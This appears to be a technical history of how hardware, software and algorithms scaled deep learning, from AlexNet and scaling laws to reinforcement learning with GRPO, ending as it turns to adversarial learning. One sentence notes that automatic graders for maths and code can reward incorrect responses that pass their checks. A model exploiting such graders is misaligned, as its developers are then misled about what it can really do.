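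Large matrix multiplications can do enough computation per byte moved from memory to run a chip at full speed, because they use each number many times. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes 2 million FLOP. At 2 bytes per number, the two matrices and the answer take up 60,000 bytes, so the chip does 33 FLOP per byte, and an H100 could run at no more than about 11% of its full speed. With 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ratio is 333, which is enough. This is one reason to train on many examples at a time, since a single example would use each weight only once each time it was loaded from memory.

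### 16,000 CPU cores or 12 graphics cards

One way to get more computing power was to connect many ordinary processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 of Google's machines, with 16,000 CPU cores. The training data were 10 million unlabelled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input from its own internal features, so each image served as its own target output.

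They trained five copies of the network, each split across 169 machines and given a fifth of the pictures. The copies sent their gradients to a set of central servers, which held the current weights. No copy waited for the others, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy, but the copies sometimes used slightly outdated weights.

After training, the researchers looked for individual units that responded to faces. The best unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters taken at random from the training pictures, a fairer comparison, scored 74%. When the researchers removed the pictures containing faces and trained again, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The network had therefore learned about faces from pictures that nobody had labeled as containing them.

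In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing), Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) obtained a similar result with three machines, each holding four GTX 680 graphics cards. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days, and its best face unit reached 88.2%.

The graphics cards were so fast that the connections between machines limited the speed of training. A card could compute the slopes for 250 million weights in milliseconds per picture, but those slopes take up a gigabyte, and sending them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds. Coates and colleagues used InfiniBand, a type of connection common in supercomputers, which carried up to 56 gigabits a second and could in principle send the gigabyte in about 0.14 seconds.

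They also changed the network to suit the chip. Each unit took its input from a small window of the image, and their first program to compute this ran at 300 billion FLOP a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Grouping the units into blocks that shared a window turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 702 and 885 billion.

The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for the GPU system. The $20,000 figure fits the three-machine version rather than the full 16-machine cluster, whose 64 graphics cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price of $499 each.

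Coates and colleagues used the full cluster to train a network with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. Its best units scored 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats, slightly below the smaller network's 88.2% and 73.0%. Adding non-linear functions and tuning the settings extensively raised the larger network's scores only slightly, and the researchers thought networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

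### AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, used far less equipment than either of these. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report training it in five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists a launch price of $499 for the standard 1.5-gigabyte version.

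AlexNet has eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional: a small group of weights slides across the whole picture, so the same weights can detect an edge in any part of it. This reduces the number of weights to learn. The network was still too large for one card, so the researchers put half the units on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The contest's main measure was how often the correct label was missing from a network's five highest-ranked labels. This error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower for the two-card network than for a single-card network with half as many units in its convolutional layers.

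Several choices besides the hardware mattered. The units used the function max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a test, a smaller network reached a given accuracy six times faster with this function than with the traditional S-shaped one. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks as large as theirs without it.

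The network was also prone to memorising its training pictures, because it had 60 million weights while the labels on the 1.2 million pictures, at about 10 bits each, contained only about 12 million bits. The researchers therefore trained on shifted and mirrored versions of the pictures, which the CPU prepared while the graphics cards processed the previous batch. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each example so that no unit can depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which would have been less practical on slower chips.

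The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, so it would still have won easily. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and they expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve the results.

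### Software that works out the slopes

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote and published their own GPU code for convolution and every other operation. Google's system handled communication between machines automatically, but users still had to write a forward-pass function and a backward-pass function for each kind of layer. Anyone who changed the network had to work out the new slopes by hand, and a mistake could make the network learn badly without stopping the program.

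Automatic differentiation removes that work. Every calculation in a network consists of basic operations, such as multiplication and addition, whose slopes are known. The programmer writes only the forward pass. The software records each operation and its inputs, then goes through the record in reverse and multiplies the slopes together. For the two-weight network above, the programmer would write two multiplications and the formula for the error, and the software would carry out steps 2 to 5.

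*A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) gives the dates of the main frameworks, the software packages that people use to build and train networks. Theano, an early framework with automatic differentiation, dates from 2010. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and PyTorch followed in 2016 and JAX in 2018. In Theano and the first versions of TensorFlow, a user had to describe the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch records the calculation as an ordinary Python program runs, so a user can inspect intermediate numbers or change the network from one example to the next. JAX takes a Python function and returns another function that computes its derivatives. Its compiler translates the calculation into efficient instructions for a particular chip, so the same code can run on NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPU processors.

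Open-source frameworks clearly saved each research group from writing its own GPU code, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had to do. Dean writes that the importance of these frameworks "cannot be overstated", but he led much of Google's work on them and is not neutral. Nobody has measured their effect separately from that of faster chips.

### Numbers with fewer digits

Scientific programs usually store each number in 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks work with much less precision. According to Dean, 16 bits are generally enough for training, and 8 or even 4 for using a trained network. Shorter numbers take up less memory and less time to move, and they can be multiplied by smaller circuits, so more of these circuits fit on a chip.

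Rounding can still stop a network from learning. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit number but keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. If a weight is 1 and a training step should add 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, and a thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged. The usual remedy is to do the matrix multiplications in 16 bits and add the changes to a 32-bit copy of the weights.

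8-bit formats need additional techniques because they can represent few distinct values. In MXFP8, for example, each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, so blocks of very small or very large numbers can both use the available values.

Much of the progress in chips came from using shorter numbers. An H100's general-purpose circuits do about 67 trillion FLOP a second with 32-bit numbers, 42 times as many as a GTX 580. Its special circuits for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers are about 15 times as fast as its 32-bit circuits.

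### Pre-training and scaling laws

Faster chips made it possible to train networks on more data than anyone could label. Le and colleagues then trained their network on labelled ImageNet pictures, starting from the weights it had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. The network classified 15.8% of pictures correctly among about 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best result. AlexNet's designers skipped the unlabelled stage to keep their experiments simple, although they expected it to help. For several years after 2012, most of the best image recognition systems were trained only on labelled pictures.

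Pre-training became standard in language first. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61. The average loss over a large amount of text falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Scaling laws are formulas that describe this decline.

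In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, found that the published constants did not fit DeepMind's results well. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

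For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the corrected formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53,

which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.08. Using ten times as many parameters on the same text would reduce the second term to 0.16, but the third would stay at 0.356 however large the model became.

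Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. GPT-3 accordingly had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that 100 times the compute would train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. Their results implied about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on most benchmarks. Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

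A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but that amount doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models need less compute to run, so developers often train them well past this ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Scaling laws describe past results, and their constants depend on the text and the design of the network. They predict only the average loss. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but scaling laws do not predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

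### How long a training run takes

The same model, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, makes a convenient example of the cost. Under the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

No chip runs at full speed throughout training, because it sometimes has to wait for data. MaxText's *Performance metrics* defines the fraction it achieves, called model FLOP utilisation, as the useful FLOP per second divided by the chip's peak. A reasonable figure is 40%.

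| | GTX 580 (2010) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FLOP per second | 1.58 trillion (32-bit) | 989 trillion (16-bit) |
| Speed at 40% of peak | 0.63 trillion | 396 trillion |
| Time for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.0 years | 3.5 days |
| Memory | 1.5 GB (3 GB on AlexNet's cards) | 80 GB |

The answer for the H100 is based on 989 trillion FLOP a second, the speed of the version for large servers. A slower version on a plug-in card reaches 756 trillion and would take 4.6 days. NVIDIA also advertises 1,979 trillion, but this applies only when half the weights are zero in a particular pattern, which is not the case in ordinary training.

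The assumption that the GTX 580 ran at 40% of its peak speed is not too high. Coates and colleagues measured 798 to 1,015 billion FLOP a second for the main operations of their network on an overclocked card, well above the 632 billion that 40% implies.

The six years are hypothetical because the card had too little memory for the job. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each step. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs 16 gigabytes, plus space for the stored outputs of each layer. The 32-bit weights alone would take up 4 gigabytes, more than either of AlexNet's cards had.

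### Splitting a model across chips

Training a model the size of GPT-3 takes about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which would keep a single H100 busy for about 25 years at 40% of its peak speed. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer state would fill 2.8 terabytes, which requires the memory of at least 35 H100s. The work therefore has to be divided among many chips, and there are three main ways to do this.

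Data parallelism gives each chip a copy of the model and a different share of the examples. The chips compute their gradients separately, average them and apply the same update to every copy. Google used a looser version in 2012, with five copies of a model that ran without waiting for one another. The chips need to communicate only once per training step, but in its simplest form the method requires the whole model to fit on each chip.

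If the model is too large for that, engineers can divide it by layer, with the first few layers on one chip, the next few on another, and so on. Each chip passes only its last layer's outputs to the next, so the connections can be fairly slow. But the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish, so with four chips and one batch of examples, each chip works only a quarter of the time. Cutting the batch into 16 pieces and sending them through one after another, as on an assembly line, reduces the idle time to 3/19, or about 16%.

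Chips can also split a single layer, with each holding some of the weights and computing part of the result, as AlexNet's two cards did. This reduces the memory needed on each chip, but the chips have to exchange results during almost every layer. It works best among chips in the same server, where H100s can send each other up to 450 gigabytes a second, compared with about 50 over a typical connection between servers. Large training runs usually combine all three methods.

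The stored outputs of the layers can take more memory than the weights. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a 64-layer model, 8,192 numbers wide, that processes 4 million tokens per step. Keeping every intermediate result for the backward pass would take 84 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 1,000 H100s. Engineers therefore store only some of the results and recalculate the rest during the backward pass.

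The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used these techniques. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pre-training on a large collection of mostly code. It did this on NVIDIA's B300 chips in the 8-bit MXFP8 format, mostly with sequences of about 32,000 tokens and then with sequences of up to 256,000.

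Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain alternative sub-networks, called "experts", and a small additional network chooses a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters count in the formula for training FLOP, so each token takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP instead of the 6.2 × 10¹² it would take if all the parameters were used. The memory saving is much smaller, because the system has to keep every expert available. At one byte each, the weights alone take up more than a terabyte, which requires the memory of four B300s. Engineers can put different experts on different chips, which adds a fourth way to divide a model, but each token's data then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

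Cursor found that the loss on its own code fell by about the same amount each time the training in this stage doubled. To test whether a lower loss was useful, it gave a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, three different amounts of extra pre-training and then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss scored higher. Three versions of one model are not much evidence, but the result supports the usual reason for using so much computation to predict text, which is that the later stages of training then start from a better model.

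## Reinforcement learning at scale

Pre-training uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning, which Cursor ran afterward, a program produces its own training data by attempting a task thousands or millions of times. Its developers therefore have to pay for the attempts as well as the learning. Much of the progress since 2013 has come from producing attempts more cheaply or from starting with a model that needs fewer of them.

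### States, actions, rewards and policies

RL treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the program receives a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment, the real or simulated setting in which the program acts, then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The program chooses its action in each state by a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to increase the reward. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are movements of the paddle, and the reward is any change in the score. One complete attempt, from the first state to the last, is called a rollout.

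The program tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. If it is 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now adds 0.37 to the return.

A reward gives a program much less guidance than a label because it rates only the answer the program tried, without showing the right one. The program has to try other actions to find out whether they are better. Rewards can also be rare. If a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each from four possible actions, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. When a reward arrives, it may follow thousands of steps, many of which did not contribute to it. The program can identify the useful actions only by comparing many attempts.

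### Atari games and the deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Its policy is then simply to pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the training program compares the estimate for the action taken with a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 0.50, moving left brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.792, and gradient descent moves the 0.50 towards it. Value spreads backwards in this way from moves that score to the moves that prepare for them. This happens roughly one step at a time, which is another reason the method needs so much play.

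Most earlier RL programs that worked from images relied on hand-designed features. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced these with a convolutional network that received only the screen, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. Combining such networks with Q-learning was considered unstable because successive frames are nearly identical and a change in policy changes the data.

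The researchers therefore stored the latest million frames in a "replay memory" and trained on random batches of 32 drawn from it. They also made the program act at random part of the time, so that it would keep discovering alternatives. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

DQN used the GPU convolution code from AlexNet, described in the previous section. That code required square images, so the researchers cropped the Atari screen to a square. Simulating one frame of a game took much less computation than choosing a move, so the network chose a move only every few frames and the program repeated it in between.

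After 10 million frames of training per game, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. DeepMind then extended the work to 49 games, and Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) reports that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them, using the same network design and settings for every game. The larger version trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, whereas people can pick up the basics of Breakout in minutes.

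Reinforcement learning with a neural network had already worked once, in the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon reached the level of the best human backgammon players. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues took the approach further, but it combined two decades of hardware improvements with newer networks and algorithms, so its success does not show how much the hardware contributed.

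### Running many attempts at once

DQN learned from one copy of a game at a time. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) ran 16 copies in parallel on an ordinary 16-core CPU. Each copy had its own player, which computed changes to a shared set of weights and applied them without waiting for the others. The players were usually in different parts of the game, so their combined experience was varied enough to train without DQN's replay memory.

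Their best method, A3C, trains a policy, which gives a probability for each action, together with an estimate of the expected return from each state. The advantage is the actual return minus this estimate. If the estimate is 10 and the actual return is 12, the advantage is +2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table shows results on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester.

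| Method | Hardware and training time per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One GPU, 8 days | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Best later version of DQN | One GPU, 8 days | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 16 CPU cores, 1 day | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C with a memory layer | 16 CPU cores, 4 days | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C achieved the highest mean score in half the training time, without a GPU. Its median score was lower than that of the best DQN version, so its lead in the mean came from very high scores on some games. Going from one player to 16 made A3C train 12.5 times faster. One-step Q-learning trained 24.1 times faster, a gain larger than the number of players, because the more varied experience also reduced the amount of play it needed.

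These results complicate the idea that GPUs made deep RL possible. An earlier DeepMind system, Gorila, had used 130 machines to speed up DQN, but A3C got better average results on a single machine through a change in the algorithm. GPUs still helped. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (Babaeizadeh, 2016) describes a version of A3C that split the work between a CPU and a GPU and ran much faster than the CPU version.

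OpenAI took parallel play much further with OpenAI Five, which learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 mainly by playing against itself. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 moves by each player, so a reward only for winning would have been very hard to learn from. OpenAI added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as collecting gold. In June 2018 the system used 128,000 CPU cores, mostly to run copies of the game, and 256 GPUs to train the network. It played about 180 years of Dota every day. By April 2019, when it beat the world champions, it had played about 45,000 years over ten months.

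Few organisations could afford 128,000 cores. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, made training robots in simulation cheaper by running both the physics and the neural network on the GPU. Earlier systems simulated the robot's movements on the CPU and ran the network on the GPU, so data had to travel between them at every step. Isaac Gym keeps thousands of simulated robots in GPU memory and updates them all together. On a single A100 GPU, a four-legged "ant" learned to run in about 20 seconds and a humanoid in about 4 minutes.

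In Isaac Gym, a simulated robot hand learned to turn a cube to a target position in 35 minutes on the same chip. In 2018 OpenAI had used 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs for 50 hours to train a simulated hand on a similar task. OpenAI's task was harder because its policy also had to work on a real hand, which the researchers prepared it for by randomly varying properties such as friction and weight, but the difference in hardware is still very large. Isaac Gym did not help with tasks that are hard to simulate, which included written reasoning until language models could attempt it.

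### Language models and automatic graders

The same framework fits a language model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is a complete response. The reward comes from a grader, which can be a person, another model or a program. OpenAI and others first used RL on language models mainly to make responses match human preference ratings. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can grade responses by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. Such a check takes very little compute and can run millions of times, but it also rewards incorrect responses that pass.

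Pre-training gives RL its first successes. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so nearly every reward would be zero. A pre-trained model solves some problems from the start, and RL can then make the kinds of solutions that worked more likely.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained in this way to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI showed that its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose with more RL training and with more computation spent on each answer, but published few details of the method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training. DeepSeek's most informative experiment was R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly after pre-training, without any human-written solutions to imitate. Fixed rules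 set its rewards by checking the answer and the format of each response. During RL, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work.

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. That makes about 5.3 million attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training.

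### How GRPO turns scores into learning

DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. A3C needs an estimate of the expected return to judge whether an attempt went well. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the average score of the group as the estimate, which removes the need to train a second network. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

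Suppose the model makes 8 attempts. 2 succeed and score 1, and 6 fail and score 0. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero. Here the sum is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding.

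Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. An incorrect step in a successful attempt gets the same positive advantage as the step that corrected it. Over many attempts, these errors in credit tend to average out because incorrect steps appear more often in failed attempts.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
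|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If all attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The choice of problems therefore matters a great deal. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they stopped using any problem that the model had already solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

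Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, and chips do this inefficiently. In pre-training, a chip processes all the tokens of a text together, because it already has them. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the weights from memory for every new token. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form. An H100 can read them about 209 times a second, so it can add at most about 209 tokens a second to a single response, however fast its arithmetic. Writing many responses at once only partly solves the problem. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pre-training uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20%. An appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10%.

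### What more computing buys

By 2025, companies were increasing their RL compute quickly without scaling laws like those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

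R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value for their final recipe, a run makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

The researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the extrapolated curve closely matched the next 50,000 hours. They also found that training methods have different ceilings, and that some methods that lead early finish behind. The chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from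 52% to 61%. In the final recipe, though, the same change made little difference to the smaller model.

A performance ceiling is specific to the model, the set of problems and the training method. Longer responses and larger batches raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. More pre-training is therefore one way to reduce the RL compute needed to reach a given performance.

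Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed number of attempts. The total is

C = problems per step × attempts per problem × training steps

In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On fairly easy problems, which the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at about 512, and even 2,048 attempts gave no further improvement. The extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, which it initially solved at most 6% of the time, they helped it find solutions. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, and if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts have only an 8% chance of including a success, while 512 have a 99% chance.

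Both of these studies concern language models, but Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) returned to games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used a close relative of A3C to train players on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores, fights and descends through dungeons. Average scores did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, so the researchers compared trained players on the same set of game levels, counted who scored higher on each, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, which means that a player trained with ten times the compute would do better about 80% of the time.

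At 100 times the compute of the largest runs used to derive the formula, its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. The Craftax player still set a record, earning 54.0% of the maximum reward compared with 20.6% for the best published result. It had trained on 135 billion frames, and the earlier player on 4 billion. The researchers doubt that one scaling law holds for every environment, because at one point in Craftax a smaller network did better than a larger one with the same compute. Players had learned to fight enemies but largely stopped once they could enter the dungeon, which brought more reward. Replacing one skill with another required no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames.

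Companies have gone far beyond R1-Zero's 3.75%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that this predecessor of Composer 2 was trained with 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training. Cursor gives no absolute figures and doesn't name the base model, and post-training can more easily exceed pre-training compute when the base model is small. Still, the announcement shows that RL is no longer always a small addition at the end of training.

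### Does RL teach too little for its cost?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that RL is an extremely inefficient way to train language models. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much information a model can learn from in pre-training and in RL. Late in pre-training, each token still supplies about 3 bits, because the model can't fully predict it. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole attempt supplies at most 1 bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord estimates that a long software task can take a million. RL would then supply tens of thousands to millions of times less information per token than pre-training.

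R1-Zero is a good test of this reasoning. DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The 5.3 million attempts in RL supplied at most 5.3 million bits. RL used only 3.75% of the compute, but pre-training still supplied about 300,000 times as much information per unit of compute.

The premise that reinforcement learning (RL) supplies little information still holds. Thinking Machines, an AI company, starts from the same reasoning and estimates that a model learns about 1,000 times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning when attempts are thousands of tokens long. If so, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to hold what the model learns. The company tested this and found that training about 3 million added weights, while leaving the 8 billion original ones fixed, worked as well as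 training the whole model.

A model can improve considerably from very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7.6 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Adjusting all the parameters raised the score to 55.2%, so 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement. On school-level word problems, RL with 13 parameters reached 91% and imitation of written solutions reached 83%. The researchers note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed more parameters for the same gain, which suggests that RL was partly bringing out abilities already there.

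*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative essay from July 2026, argues that most of the information in text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a reward is entirely about success at the task. A few bits of reward information can be enough when the pre-trained model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they can't teach a language from nothing. This also explains why the Atari and Dota projects needed enormous amounts of play, since their networks started with random weights and had to learn everything from the score.

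Ord had allowed for some of this. He wrote that bits differ in value and that graders could give partial credit, and he suggested that RL would lead to a loss of breadth. Pre-training improves a model on thousands of subjects at once, while RL would improve mainly the tasks that developers choose. That remains plausible, but counting bits can't show whether it is true.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's test results to compare the gains from RL training with those from using more computation per answer. In the charts for o1, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 20% to 80%. The next model, o3, improved at a similar rate, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold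 increase in RL training. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL would soon stop producing gains at low cost, and that further gains would depend on letting models write more for each answer, which adds to the cost of every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to this second argument. It accepts that RL gains come largely through longer responses and that extra computation at the time of use is often the better choice. But it considers the evidence on RL thin, because the slopes were read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord had found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which answers part of this objection but not Epoch AI's other point, that better methods change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though with far less compute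 than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost.

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of using models is a smaller burden than Ord suggests, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

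The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is therefore best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models on one competition. Models have continued to improve quickly since Ord wrote, which counts against his view that cheap progress was almost finished. But companies publish too little about their RL compute to show how much of the improvement came from it.

His point about budgets holds regardless of the slope because it is arithmetic. When RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total training cost by about 9%. When the two cost the same, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's later training was RL, another twentyfold increase in RL, like the one from Composer 1, would multiply the total, including the base model's pre-training, by more than ten.

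## Adversarial learning at scale

In adversarial learning, the difficulty of the task changes as the opponent adapts, whereas an Atari game stays equally hard throughout training. Researchers use the term for three practices that have little in common technically. In generative adversarial networks, one network learns to produce pictures that another can't tell from real ones. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors. In self-play, a copy or partner of the program acts as its opponent or sets its tasks. More computing power improved all three, but generative adversarial networks still lost their lead in image generation.

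### Generative adversarial networks

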